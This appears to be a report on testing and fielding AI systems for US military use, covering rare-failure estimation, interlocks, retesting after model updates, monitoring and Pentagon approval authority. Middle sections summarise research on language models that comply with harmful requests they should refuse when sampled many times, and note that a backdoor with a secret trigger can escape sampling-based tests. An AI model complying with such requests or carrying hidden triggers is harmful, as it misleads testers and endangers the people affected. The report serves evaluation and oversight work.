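Suppose a recognizer fails only on snow-covered trucks at dusk, which make up one scene in a million. If testers raise the share of these scenes to 10% in a test of 1,000 scenes, about 100 trials will fail, and each will count as 0.00001 of a failure. The estimated failure rate is then about one in a million, with a margin of error of about 19%. Random sampling would need about 110 million scenes for the same precision.

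The testers in this example already knew roughly where the failures were. Suppose the recognizer also fails on another kind of scene, which accounts for 1 in 100,000 scenes in use but almost never appears in the test. The true rate is then 11 in a million, but the estimate will usually stay near one in a million, and its margin of error will not reveal the problem. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) describes this weakness as under-coverage. If the test happens to include one of the neglected failures, the correction gives it a very large weight, which makes the estimate unstable.

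Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, compared several estimation methods in a setting where they could check the answers. They used three tiny language models, with one, two and four layers, and eight simple recipes for generating random text. For each recipe they chose up to 256 tokens that the model rarely produced, and each method had to estimate how often random text would lead to each token. They found the true rates, between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion, by running about 4.3 billion inputs, but limited each method to about 65,000 runs. The table converts the methods' squared-error scores for the four-layer model into a typical error.

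| Method | Typical error |
|---|---|
| The same guess for every token | Factor of 14 |
| Extrapolation from the model's internal state | Factor of 9 |
| Importance sampling, with each input token drawn separately | Factor of 7 |
| Importance sampling, with input tokens drawn jointly | Factor of 5 |

Importance sampling did best, but even its better version was typically off by a factor of five after Wu and Hilton had adjusted each method's estimates using true rates for other tokens. A tester of a new system would not have those rates.

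The method based on the model's internal state splits that state into two parts and recombines parts from different runs, so 65,000 runs yield about 4.3 billion artificial ones. This is accurate only if the two parts vary independently, and Wu and Hilton found that they were not independent enough. They still see promise in the approach because, unlike importance sampling, it does not require finding inputs that cause the failure, which is sometimes impossible. A backdoor with a secret trigger may be one such case.

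In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) scored the methods on the same models in a way that did not require that adjustment. For the rarest outputs, importance sampling often found no input that produced them and gave an estimate of zero. This error would be dangerous in an acceptance test, because testers could take the zero as proof that the system never fails.

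Parulekar and Liu also adapted a method called multilevel splitting, which breaks a rare event into a sequence of more common ones. Suppose one run in ten reaches a warning level, one in ten of those reaches a worse level, and so on through six levels. The chance of reaching the sixth level is then one in a million, but each step requires only enough runs to estimate a one-in-ten chance. Their version came closer to the true rates on average than extrapolation from the internal state, but its errors varied more from token to token.

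The older extrapolation method tended to overestimate failure rates, so it did better when scoring penalized underestimates heavily. An acceptance test should probably penalize them heavily too, since an underestimate can lead to troops being given a bad system. But this tendency does not provide a confidence bound, and nobody knows whether it would hold for a larger model.

In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) studied full answers from five larger models to 313 harmful requests that the models are supposed to refuse. When Llama-3.1-8B gave its single most likely answer to each request, it complied with 1.6% of them. When it gave 10,000 randomly sampled answers to each, it complied at least once with 74% of them. A test with one answer per request would have missed most of these failures.

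Angell and colleagues estimated the failure rate for each request by altering the model's internal activations so that it complied more often, then correcting for the change. This needed a tenth to a twentieth as many samples as ordinary testing, and 500 were enough to estimate rates of around 1 in 10,000. They checked the estimates against 10,000 ordinary answers per request, too few to confirm much lower rates. They also found that innocent rewording could change the failure rate by several orders of magnitude, so testers need estimates for many wordings. The method requires access to the model's activations and to the probability of each answer, which a supplier may refuse to provide.

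Adaptive stress testing searches for likely failures instead of estimating their total probability. Researchers developed it for ACAS X, a system that helps aircraft avoid midair collisions. At each step of a simulated encounter, a learning algorithm chooses disturbances, such as sensor errors or slow pilot responses. The algorithm receives a reward for causing a collision and a penalty for using improbable disturbances, so it looks for the most likely path to failure.

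If adaptive stress testing finds a failure path with a probability of 1 in 100,000, the simulated system fails at least that often. The total failure probability could be much higher because the search may have missed other paths. If the simulator is accurate, the method can therefore show that a system exceeds a failure limit, but it can't show that the system meets one.

### Extrapolating from near misses

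Even if no test input causes a failure, some inputs come closer than others, and testers can use the closest ones to forecast what will happen with many more inputs. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, estimated this closeness for each query as the probability $p$ that a model would produce a particular harmful output. They converted it to a score, $\psi=-\ln(-\ln p)$. Extreme value theory, the statistics of very high and very low values, suggests that the highest scores often follow a line:

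$$\ln(\text{share of queries scoring above }\psi)\approx a\psi+b.$$

Jones and colleagues fitted the line to the ten highest scores in the test and extended it.

Suppose the probability of a harmful output is $10^{-6}$ for the riskiest query in 100 and $10^{-4}$ for the riskiest in 1,000. The tenfold increase in queries shrinks the exponent by a third. On the fitted line, each further tenfold increase shrinks it by another third, which gives forecasts of about 0.2% for the riskiest query in 10,000 and 1.7% for the riskiest in 100,000.

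In their tests on dangerous chemical and biological information, Jones and colleagues used 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast how bad the worst of 10,000 to 90,000 would be. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. But the average error was a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have been very far off. A simpler method that fitted a curve to all the scores did worse, with an average error of a factor of about 250.

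The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the simpler method. A 34% rate is respectable for a best guess, but a 95% upper bound should be too low at most 5% of the time. Jones and colleagues also drew the test and later queries from the same source. They left changes in the kinds of queries for future work, though a military system may face such a change on the first day of a war.

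In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) found a case where the method consistently failed. They measured the probability that a model's reply to a real user prompt marked as toxic would begin with an offensive word. For all eleven models they tested, the forecast of the highest probability was too low. In one example, which they chose to illustrate a large error, they used 250 prompts to forecast the highest probability among another 2,050, only about eight times as many, and the forecast was too low by a factor of about 60.

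The method assumes that the line stays straight beyond the tested range and that the test includes the kinds of input that cause the worst failures. If the system behaves differently on a rare kind of input than on common ones, a forecast based only on the common ones cannot be reliable.

They propose retraining the model to make its failures easier to forecast. In two artificial tasks, this reduced the average squared forecast error by factors of 14 to 60. On the toxic prompts, where they tried to change the model as little as possible, the error typically fell by a factor of about three. A military buyer could ask suppliers for this kind of training, but nobody appears to have tried it on a weapon or targeting system.

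### Starting from an engineering argument

Conservative Bayesian inference combines a failure-free test with a limited belief about the system, and assumes the worst about everything the belief leaves open. It therefore doesn't need the complete prior distribution that ordinary Bayesian plans require, which few experts could justify. *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) describes an early form of the idea, which starts with an expert's claim about a system.

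Suppose engineers have confidence $\theta$ that the failure rate is at most $\varepsilon$, and the requirement is a higher rate, $b$. In the worst case, the rate is exactly $\varepsilon$ if the engineers are right and just above $b$ if they are wrong. After $n$ trials without a failure, the confidence that the system meets the requirement is at least

$$\frac{\theta(1-\varepsilon)^n}{\theta(1-\varepsilon)^n+(1-\theta)(1-b)^n}.$$

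If the engineers are 90% confident that the failure rate is 1 in 1,000,000 and the requirement is 1 in 100,000, about 83,000 failure-free trials are enough for 95% confidence that the system meets the requirement. Without the engineers' prior confidence, about 300,000 would be needed.

Under the formula, testing adds no guaranteed confidence when the believed limit on the failure rate equals the required limit. If both are one in a million, guaranteed confidence stays at 90% however many trials succeed, because the true rate could be just above that limit.

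The other danger is that the engineers' 90% confidence has no good basis. For a neural network, it is hard to see what would justify that much confidence in a failure rate of one in a million before testing. A system with a true failure rate of 1 in 100,000 has a 44% chance of getting through 83,000 trials without a failure, compared with 5% for the longer test.

### Interlocks, geographic limits and abort functions

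If testers cannot show that a model almost never errs, engineers can try to limit what happens when it does. An interlock blocks an action unless a separate condition holds. A geographic limit prevents a weapon from firing outside an assigned area, and an abort function lets a person or another computer cancel an attack. British nuclear regulators took this approach in the early 1990s. Their guidelines, according to Littlewood and Strigini, did not let designers assume that safety-critical software would fail less than once in 10,000 demands. A plant that needed a lower risk had to have separate safety mechanisms.

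Testing a model and its interlock separately can take far fewer trials than testing them together. Suppose the model wrongly recommends a strike in 1 engagement in 1,000, and the interlock fails to block 1 wrongful strike in 1,000. If the failures are independent, a wrongful strike gets through once in a million engagements. Testers can check that each failure rate is no higher than 1 in 1,000 with about 3,000 failure-free trials. A simple interlock is also easier to test than the model if a computer can run through its inputs quickly.

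The calculation holds only if the interlock's failures are independent of the model's errors. If the interlock fails in 5% of the cases where the model errs, a wrongful strike gets through once in 20,000 engagements, which is 50 times the calculated rate. A separate test of the interlock could still show a failure rate of 1 in 1,000, because the model would be right in most of the situations tested.

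Testing whether the interlock fails independently of the model also requires sampling rare failures. To show that the interlock fails on no more than 1 in 1,000 of the model's own errors, testers need about 3,000 such errors. The model errs once in 1,000 engagements, so collecting that many takes about 3 million trials. Testers can plant errors instead, but an interlock, like a human operator, may catch planted errors more often than real ones.

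Butler and Finelli made the same argument about backup software. They considered three programs, written by separate teams, that vote on every output. If each fails once in a million inputs and the failures are independent, the chance that a majority fails during an hour with one input per second is about 1 in 100 million. If the failures are not independent, that chance could be anything from zero to about 1%.

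In an experiment by Knight and Leveson that Butler and Finelli describe, 27 versions of a program each processed a million inputs. The versions failed together much more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Shared mistakes by programmers are one possible explanation, and Littlewood and Strigini offer another, that some inputs are harder than others. If one version fails on an input, that input is probably hard, so another version is more likely to fail on it too.

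Even an interlock that works on a different principle from the model can share a cause of failure with it. Jamming satellite navigation could lead a drone to misidentify a building and also make its geographic limit useless. An outdated map could cause errors in both the model's output and a list of protected sites. An operator who can abort the attack may be looking at the same blurred image that caused the model's error, and an enemy may have jammed the link that carries the abort command.

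A geographic limit also leaves the error rate inside the area unchanged. It reduces harm only if few civilians are there, and a fishing boat may enter after the commander has drawn the boundary. A limit on the number of weapons per aircraft caps the harm one mistake can do, but if 500 drones carry the same model, the same unusual scene could cause all of them to make the same error.

Interlocks can also block valid engagements. If one blocks 5% of them, a crew may switch it off, leaving the risk at that of the model alone. Testers therefore need to measure how often an interlock blocks valid actions as well as how often it misses wrongful ones. Kapusta and colleagues list ensuring that an AI system fails safely in extreme battlefield conditions among the challenges that go beyond many conventional software tests.

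Interlocks are still useful despite these objections. Even the interlock that missed 5% of the model's errors would prevent 95% of the wrongful strikes. But a claimed failure rate of one in a million needs a physical or engineering reason why the model and the interlock would not fail together.

### Thresholds that no present test can verify

The lowest failure rate that live trials can practically verify is usually between 1 in 100 and 1 in 1,000. A program that can run 10 live engagements a day needs about ten months to verify a rate of 1 in 1,000 and more than eight years to verify 1 in 10,000. With recorded scenes, a well-funded program could probably verify 1 in 100,000, and perhaps one in a million for a narrow task with cheap, reliable ground truth. Those results would apply only to the mix of conditions in the recordings.

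No current test can verify a limit of 1 in 10 million or stricter for a learned model that operates in open, changing conditions. Random sampling would take about 30 million independent trials. The other methods need fewer trials, but they assume that testers know how often dangerous conditions occur, where the failures are, or how extreme scores behave beyond the tested range.

Random trials, however many, cannot establish a failure limit even as high as 1% when an opponent is free to choose the inputs or when the system operates in a condition that the test did not include.

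Model updates further reduce what testers can verify. If a supplier replaces the model every 30 days, testers running 1,000 trials a day can verify a failure rate no lower than about 1 in 10,000 before the next version arrives. Verifying the limit of 1 in 253,000 worked out earlier for the Iran campaign would take about 758,000 failure-free trials, or just over two years at that pace.

Many military programs will never set limits that strict. Littlewood and Strigini observed that military systems often have looser safety requirements than similar civil ones because their users also need protection from the enemy, a need that favors sophisticated technology over simple, conservative designs. If a program needs a limit of one in a million, its requirement should separate what testers will measure from what engineers will assume. For example, it could require tests to show that the model errs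 in at most 1 engagement in 1,000 and that the interlock misses at most 1 wrongful strike in 1,000. It could then state the assumption that the two fail independently, with the engineering reasons for it.

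## Fielding decisions and testing again after updates

After a test, an official has to decide whether to field the system, often with important questions still open. The decision is based on evidence about one version of the model. If the supplier replaces that version a month later, the official needs to know how much of the evidence still applies.

### What a test report should contain

A usable report gives an upper bound on the failure rate, the conditions the bound covers, the failures testers saw, and the conditions they did not test. Suppose a recognizer is allowed to mislabel at most 5% of civilian trucks, and a test produces these results.

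| Conditions | Trucks | Mislabeled | Observed rate | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear day | 300 | 6 | 2% | 3.9% |
| Clear night | 200 | 4 | 2% | 4.5% |
| Snow | 40 | 5 | 12.5% | 24.5% |
| Fog | 0 | None | Unknown | None |

Pooling all 540 trucks would give a failure rate of 2.8% with an upper bound of 4.2%. The recognizer would then seem to meet its limit, although its failure rate probably exceeds that limit in snow and nobody has tested it in fog.

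The report should also describe the individual failures. If four of the five trucks in the snow had white tarpaulins and the recognizer called them rocket launchers, engineers know what to fix and crews know what to check. The Department of Defense manual on AI testing requires each test strategy to include a model card, a short document on a model's capabilities, limitations and performance. The official would learn very little from a card with a single accuracy figure. The report should also give the system's exact version and settings, any trials the scorers excluded, and any earlier attempts at the same test.

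### The official's options

With these results, the official could reject the recognizer and send it back for retraining, or order more trials in snow and fog. If the unit will operate only in clear weather, the official could accept it.

Another option is to accept the recognizer for clear weather only. That works if crews can tell when they have left the approved conditions. Snow is easy to notice, but crews could not follow a restriction to "vehicles similar to the training data" because they don't know which vehicles those are. Under the manual, testers evaluate whether users can predict what a system will do outside its expected performance range.

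The official could also field the recognizer in snow with a second analyst checking every label, and set a failure rate at which the unit must stop using it. This is risk acceptance, a named official's formal decision to field a system with a known or unresolved risk. It may be the right choice if the unit has nothing better. The checked labels also provide new evidence about how the recognizer performs in snow.

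A single pass-or-fail verdict can hide these options. FlightGlobal reports that DOT&E found a new airborne jammer, the NGJ-MB, at least as good as its predecessor against the threats on the test ranges but unsuitable for operational missions, mainly because of reliability problems. An official might reasonably send a few of these jammers to a unit with plenty of spares and hold back the rest.

### The 30-day requirement

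The Pentagon's current policy leaves little time to produce such evidence for a new model. In a January 2026 AI strategy memo, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth directs the Pentagon's AI office to set up a delivery schedule with suppliers that "enables the latest models to be deployed within 30 days of public release" (Department of War, 2026). The department must be able to deploy a model within 30 days, but an official may still decide to wait. Kane and Chaudhry overstate the policy when they describe it as a requirement to adopt frontier models, the most capable ones, in that time.

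Even so, the pressure to deploy is strong. Hegseth made the schedule a primary criterion for buying models. He listed test and evaluation among the areas where he wanted "blockers" eliminated, and created a Barrier Removal Board that can waive requirements not set by law. He also ordered metrics for deployment speed, usage and mission impact, but none specifically for error rates.

In practice the department has been slower. Officials said in December 2025 that ChatGPT and Grok would soon join GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's portal for commercial AI. Both arrived on August 31, 2026 (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal*). ChatGPT's arrival followed months of security testing (Tucker, 2026, *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today*). Both models had clearance to handle sensitive unclassified data, but that clearance concerns data security and is not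 evidence of how often their answers are wrong. Updates to a model already on the portal may go faster than these first approvals.

How much testing fits into 30 days depends mainly on how testers score the results. Suppose security and contract work takes 20 days, leaving ten for testing. If a computer can score each answer, testers may get through thousands of trials in hours. A live test with ten trials a day yields only 100 trials, which cannot rule out a failure rate of 2.9% even if none of them fail. If an expert needs 15 minutes to grade an intelligence summary, 1,500 summaries take 375 hours, or just over nine graders working for a week. A program can meet the deadline with decent evidence if it prepares the cases and recruits the graders before the supplier releases the model.

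A supplier could also change a model without telling the testers. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) requires agencies to ensure, by contract or other means, that no company can "materially modify" an AI system that troops depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. The memorandum doesn't define "materially", so a supplier may consider it routine maintenance to change how its servers store a model's parameters, even though the change could affect the error rate. The memorandum also calls for access to frontier models "without delay". It gave defense and intelligence officials 120 days, until early October, to submit standard test methods, including methods for sustaining high-security systems.

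### Evidence that survives a model change

Testers can usually reuse test cases, scoring rules and operational profiles after a model update, provided the supplier has not seen the cases. Test results for unchanged parts, such as a sensor or a mechanical interlock, also remain valid, but testers need new evidence that the interlock and the new model fail independently. The old model's failure rate does not apply to the new one, though it can serve as a baseline.

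Conventional programs also lose test evidence when designs change. In February 2025, Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that hundreds of flight hours in T-7A trainer prototypes could not count toward the aircraft's operational assessment because the design had changed so much.

An updated part can need its own test even if the original weapon has worked in combat. The US Air Force dropped 14 GBU-57 bunker-busting bombs on Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025. Their success led DOT&E to remove the bomb from its oversight list, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Testing Shows Progress on Key Air Force Missiles and Bombs*. (Fourteen independent successes alone would rule out only failure rates above 19%, so earlier tests presumably mattered too.) DOT&E still wants adequate testing of a new fuze for the bomb, according to Defense Daily's *DOT&E Advises Completion Of Adequate Testing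 For Large Penetrator Smart Fuze*.

Evidence about operators is easy to overlook. Models fail in different ways, and people who use one for months learn which outputs to check. In Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?*, Lauren Kahn, a researcher on the West Point study, worries about a slightly higher risk of automation bias just after a switch. Users may keep checking for the old model's mistakes while the new model makes different ones. Suppose operators caught 80% of the old model's errors but catch only 50% of the new one's. The number of uncaught errors will then rise unless the new model errs at most 40% as often as the old one.

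The software around a model may also depend on it. Reuters' *Palantir faces challenge to remove Anthropic from Pentagon's AI software* (2026) cites two people familiar with the matter who said that Palantir's Maven Smart System used prompts and workflows built with Claude. Prompts that work well with one model may work badly with another, so testing a replacement model on its own would not be enough.

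### Choosing a test for an update

The manual requires test plans to identify what testing each retraining needs but leaves the choice to the program. The Department of Defense guidebook on developmental testing says a revised model may need validation again. An autonomous weapon may also need a new certification under the Pentagon's directive on such weapons. Programs therefore have to keep paying for test teams and equipment that they would normally cut back after fielding.

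A full retest repeats the acceptance test on fresh cases and checks the new version against the original threshold. It provides the most evidence and costs the most.

A regression test reruns cases that the old version handled correctly, to see whether the new version fails any of them. It is good at finding a specific new fault, such as mislabeled ambulances, but it cannot measure the overall failure rate. Suppose both versions fail on 5% of 1,000 cases, independently of each other. The new version will fail on about 48 of the 950 cases that the old one got right, and succeed on about 48 of the 50 that it got wrong. A rule that allowed no new failures would reject the new version even though its overall failure rate is the same.

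A non-inferiority test checks that the new version is not worse than the old one by more than a stated margin. Suppose the old version fails 5% of the time, and the user considers a rise of 2 percentage points unacceptable. The testers want at most a 5% chance of accepting a version that is 2 points worse, and an 80% chance of accepting one that is equally good. If each version faces separate cases, the number of trials per version is

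$$n=\frac{(1.645+0.842)^2\times 2\times 0.05\times 0.95}{0.02^2}\approx 1{,}470.$$

The figures 1.645 and 0.842 are the 95th and 80th percentiles of the standard normal distribution. If the old version fails 74 times in 1,470 trials, the new one passes with up to 83 failures.

A margin of 1 point instead of 2 would take about 5,870 trials per version. Comparing rare failures takes even more, with about 12,350 trials per version needed to rule out a rise from 1 in 1,000 to 2 in 1,000.

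Testers can need fewer cases if they run both versions on the same ones, because only the cases that exactly one version fails affect the comparison. If the versions share half of their failures, exactly one version fails in 5% of cases, and about 770 cases are enough. If the versions share no more failures than chance would produce, using the same cases does not reduce the number the formula requires.

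The lack of a statistically significant difference does not establish non-inferiority. If the old version fails 5 times in 100 trials and the new one fails 10 times, the difference is not significant, but the true failure rate could have risen by as much as 11 percentage points. A small test can almost always produce a non-significant difference.

Small increases can also add up. If six updates in a row each raise the failure rate by half a percentage point, it rises from 5% to 8%, even though each update may pass a test that allows a 2-point increase over the previous version. To prevent this, testers can compare each update with the version that passed the original acceptance test, or with the threshold itself.

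| Change | Suitable test |
|---|---|
| New display or bug fix, same model | Regression test, plus a short trial with operators if the display changed |
| Same supplier retrains the model for the same use | Regression test and non-inferiority test, with separate checks of dangerous conditions |
| New supplier, new use, or less human review | Full retest, including operators |

Frequent updates also give bad versions more chances to pass. Suppose a supplier delivers 12 updates a year, all at the unacceptable level, and each test has a 5% consumer's risk. The chance of accepting at least one is

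$$1-0.95^{12}\approx 46\%.$$

That is a pessimistic case, since few suppliers would deliver 12 bad updates in a row. With two bad updates a year, the chance is about 10%. Keeping the chance at 5% even in the pessimistic case would require a consumer's risk of about 0.43% per test, which would increase the non-inferiority test from 1,470 to about 2,860 trials per version.

Testers may also reject good updates. If 12 updates are all as good as the old version and each has an 80% chance of passing, there is a 93% chance that testers will reject at least one. Rejecting a good update does little harm if the old version stays in service, but it is a problem if the supplier has stopped supporting that version.

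### The replacement of Claude in Maven

The largest publicly known model change in a fielded US military system came from a contract dispute in which Anthropic insisted on limits to how the Pentagon could use Claude. In early March 2026 the Pentagon began testing which alternatives 25 of its "power users" liked best, a senior official said in Bloomberg's *Pentagon tests rival AI models in race to replace Anthropic* (2026).

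Emil Michael, the Pentagon's research chief, said that all the Maven work had moved to other models by September. He also said that Maven's users liked newer versions of ChatGPT much better than Claude and found Grok much faster than both (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*).

User preference and speed both matter, but neither measures how often a model is wrong. People may prefer a model that writes well and sounds certain even if it makes more errors. The sample was also small. If 15 of 25 users preferred one model, the 95% confidence interval for the share among all such users would run from about 39% to 79%. The Pentagon may hold classified accuracy results, but the public evidence does not show whether Maven became more or less accurate after the change.

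### Monitoring after fielding

The manual requires a monitoring plan for fielded systems and criteria that trigger further testing. It also directs test organizations to support automatic alerts and ways to disengage a system or return it to an earlier version.

A control chart is a simple way to monitor a failure rate. Suppose reviewers score a random sample of 200 outputs each week from a system that normally fails 5% of the time. They expect about 10 failures, with a standard deviation of about 3. The usual alarm limit is three standard deviations above the average, so 20 or more failures in a week would trigger an alarm. If the true failure rate stays at 5%, the chart gives a false alarm about once every seven years.

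Keeping false alarms this rare makes detection slow. If the failure rate doubles from 5% to 10%, the alarm comes after about two weeks on average. If it rises only to 7%, the average delay is more than 14 weeks. By then, a supplier that updates monthly would have replaced the model three times, and a system that produces 10,000 outputs a week would have made about 2,900 more errors than at the old rate.

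A cumulative chart detects small increases sooner because it adds up evidence from week to week, much like Wald's sequential test. With the same rate of false alarms, it would detect the rise to 7% in about six weeks on average. Reviewing more outputs would also shorten the delay.

Both charts depend on ground truth, which is often missing in combat. Analysts usually look again at the places a force struck, so they learn more about false alarms than about misses. The strike may destroy the evidence, and a correction may arrive months later.

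One partial remedy is to have analysts review a random sample of scenes without time pressure, including scenes without an alert. Another is to place friendly vehicles in known positions and see whether the recognizer finds them, though neither remedy reproduces a camouflaged enemy.

Indirect signs of error are easier to collect but can mislead. Suppose a unit tracks how often operators overrule the model. At first the model errs 5% of the time and operators catch 90% of the errors, so they overrule 4.5% of its outputs. Later the model errs 10% of the time, but tired operators catch only half of the errors, so they overrule 5%. The override rate has barely changed, but the share of outputs with uncaught errors has risen from 0.5% to 5%. Software can also raise an alarm when the inputs change, for example at the first snowfall, but it may miss a small change that an enemy designed to fool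 the model.

Incident reports can reveal serious failures that a weekly sample misses. *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight* (Vincent, 2026) describes an October 2026 bill that would make large AI contractors report national security incidents, such as the theft of a model, within 72 hours. They would have to report serious vulnerabilities or worrying conduct by a model within seven days of learning that the problem is material. At the average pace of the Iran campaign, US forces would strike about 2,400 targets in seven days. Suppliers may also see little of what happens on classified networks, so the military needs reports from its own users.

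User reports alone do not give a failure rate, because nobody knows how many failures go unreported. Harper (2026), in *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million ‘power users’*, reports that 1.7 million people have used the portal, about 500,000 of them nearly every day. If those 500,000 people each make ten requests a day and 1% of the answers are wrong, they receive 50,000 wrong answers a day. If they filed 50 reports a day, they would be reporting one error in 1,000.

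A withdrawal trigger is a rule for when monitoring results require a unit to stop using the fielded version of a system. It has to specify the measurement, the limit, who must act and what the unit will use instead. For example, "If reviewers find 20 or more failures in a weekly sample of 200, the unit commander shall return to the previous version within 24 hours." The previous version must still be available, which a dispute with the supplier can prevent. Officials should set the trigger before fielding, because once a force depends on a system they have strong reasons to relax the limit, as they relaxed the limit for cluster munitions in 2017.

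### Fielding early or testing longer

The best argument for fielding early is that waiting also causes errors. If analysts have a 3% error rate and a recognizer has a 2% rate, as in the earlier comparison, delay causes 100 extra errors for every 10,000 trucks. Hegseth's strategy argues more broadly that the risks of moving too slowly outweigh those of "imperfect alignment", but it doesn't estimate either risk.

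Use in the field also reveals conditions that no test plan included. DOT&E has written that the complexity of software and AI "cannot be adequately tested in dedicated operational tests alone". GAO found that leading companies release a product with a basic set of useful features, then refine it repeatedly with user feedback. It recommended that the Pentagon adopt similar practices, but it also wanted testers involved earlier and more often, so its findings do not support skipping tests.

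Project Maven is the best-documented AI program that learned during use. Its performance partially recovered in Ukraine, though the size of the recovery is not public. That recovery depended on images that developers could hardly have collected before the war.

The case against fielding early is that units may notice errors too late or not at all. A bad draft of a travel form wastes only a few minutes, but a wrongful strike cannot be undone. Kane and Chaudhry also argue that hurried evaluation is self-defeating, because operators learn to distrust a model whose weaknesses nobody has identified, and then stop using it. A mandate for speed does not guarantee results either. They report that the Pentagon missed its own July 2026 deadline for the first demonstrations of its priority AI projects.

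The AARGM-ER, a conventional missile, is an example of early fielding on poor evidence. According to FlightGlobal, DOT&E expects initial operational testing to start only after the missile reaches initial operational capability, planned for early in fiscal year 2027. Only one of three tests in fiscal year 2025 succeeded. With so few trials, the 95% confidence interval for the success rate runs from about 1% to 91%. Fielding the missile early may still turn out well, but these tests give little reason to expect that.

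A program can often get the benefits of field data without relying on the new AI model. In shadow mode, the new version processes live inputs alongside the old one, but nobody acts on its output. Suppose both versions label 20,000 vehicles as military or civilian and disagree on 1,000. Analysts need to check only those 1,000 to compare the failure rates, because the versions are either both right or both wrong on the rest. If the new version is right in 520 of the disagreements and the old one in 480, testers can rule out an increase in the failure rate of more than about 0.1 percentage points, assuming the vehicles are independent.

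That comparison is far more precise than the 1,470-trial test, and it uses real operating conditions. It does not measure the errors that both versions make or how operators would respond to the new version's mistakes. The analysts also need reliable ground truth for the 1,000 disagreements, which is easier to get on a routine surveillance mission than in the first days of a war.

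## Who inside the Pentagon sets and approves the threshold

Nobody in the Pentagon decides alone how often an AI system may fail. One office states the tolerable rate, others approve the test and evaluate the results, and an official with authority to field the system accepts the remaining risk. Since 2025 the department has cut or moved several of the offices outside the military services that check these decisions.

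### From the requirement to the signature

If the Army wants a drone that finds and attacks armored vehicles without an operator choosing each target, it writes the requirement, including any limit on how often the drone may attack the wrong thing. Before the recent overhaul made each service responsible for its own requirements, DOT&E advised the joint council that reviewed them, particularly on testing new technologies, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cut to DOD’s Test Enterprise Alarms Critics, Fearing Loss of ‘Honest Broker’* (2025). Testers have therefore probably lost an early chance to object to a threshold that no test could verify.

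Authority over drones moved again in July 2026, when Hegseth ordered the creation of a "direct reporting portfolio manager" for unmanned systems (Williams, 2026, *Under new management*). The new office takes authority from the services (Scanlon, 2026, *Hegseth creates powerful new drone office, pulling authority from the military services*) and could end up approving the drone's failure rate in the Army's place.

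| Decision | Who makes it | Check from outside the service |
|---|---|---|
| Tolerable failure rate | The service that will use the system | Weaker since the joint process changed |
| Operational test plan | The service's test agency | DOT&E approves it for major programs and others on its oversight list |
| Evaluation of the results | The service's test agency | DOT&E evaluates the same programs separately |
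| Acceptance of the remaining risk | The milestone decision authority, or a more senior official for a graver hazard | Three senior officials must also approve some autonomous weapons |

Many programs avoid the checks in the last column. The middle tier of acquisition is a faster route for prototypes and rapid fielding, and in February 2026 only 15 of its roughly 110 efforts were on DOT&E's list. GAO gave these figures, which are quoted in an August letter to Hegseth from members of the armed services committees (Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren, 2026). If the Army used this route for a target recognizer that only advises an operator, it could set the threshold, run the test and accept the result without outside approval. The Army's test agency is independent of the program office, but both answer to the same service leaders.

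### The senior review of autonomous weapons

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), better known as Directive 3000.09, defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. The under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve such a weapon before formal development. It needs a second approval before fielding, with the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replacing the under secretary for research and engineering. A working group that includes DOT&E and the Pentagon's AI office supports both reviews.

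The directive exempts several kinds of weapon from this review, including those that attack only targets an operator has selected, even if software found and ranked the targets. It also exempts supervised systems that defend a base, ship or vehicle against incoming missiles and drones. The directive doesn't cover unarmed systems or cyber tools at all, and it probably doesn't cover the planning software that US forces used in the Iran campaign.

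These exemptions depend on who selects the target, not on how often the software is wrong. The Army's drone does not need the senior review if it shows each vehicle to an operator and waits for approval, but it would need the review if it used the same recognizer to attack on its own. The exemption makes sense if operators catch most errors, but it applies even if they approve nearly everything.

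At the first review, the three officials check that the program plans to test the weapon's reliability under realistic conditions, including enemy action. The testing has to meet "a sufficient standard" given the possible consequences of an unintended engagement. At the second, they check that testers have assessed the weapon's performance, that engineers can reprogram it quickly enough to correct unintended behavior, and that someone will monitor changes in its inputs, its surroundings and how units use it.

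The directive's general testing rules apply to every autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon it covers, regardless of the route the program takes or whether DOT&E oversees it. Testers must look for unanticipated behavior. After initial operational testing, they must check that changes have not weakened critical safety features. A change in how the system moves between operating states may require a new operational test of the whole weapon.

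An updated weapon needs a new senior review if its algorithms, missions, targets, environment or expected countermeasures "substantially differ" from those approved. The directive does not define "substantially." A supplier that retrains the drone's recognizer on new images may change millions of parameters without changing the code. The service that wants the update is the first to judge whether it needs a review, since the working group advises on that question only when asked.

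In urgent cases, the deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review. The waiver does not cover the directive's testing rules, so the Army would still have to test the drone before sending it to a unit.

In September 2023, a Pentagon spokesperson said the department could not comment on the review of any particular weapon, according to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023). Without knowing which weapons passed, the public cannot tell how strict the reviews are or what failure rate the reviewers accepted.

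### An acceptable level without a number

Directive 3000.09 requires programs to minimize the probability and consequences of failures. Its glossary defines this as reducing unintended engagements "to acceptable levels" while still meeting mission objectives. It adds that programs need not seek the lowest possible risk by never engaging targets, which is sensible because a drone that never fires is useless. However, the directive gives no acceptable level, and it repeatedly calls for "sufficient confidence" without specifying a confidence level.

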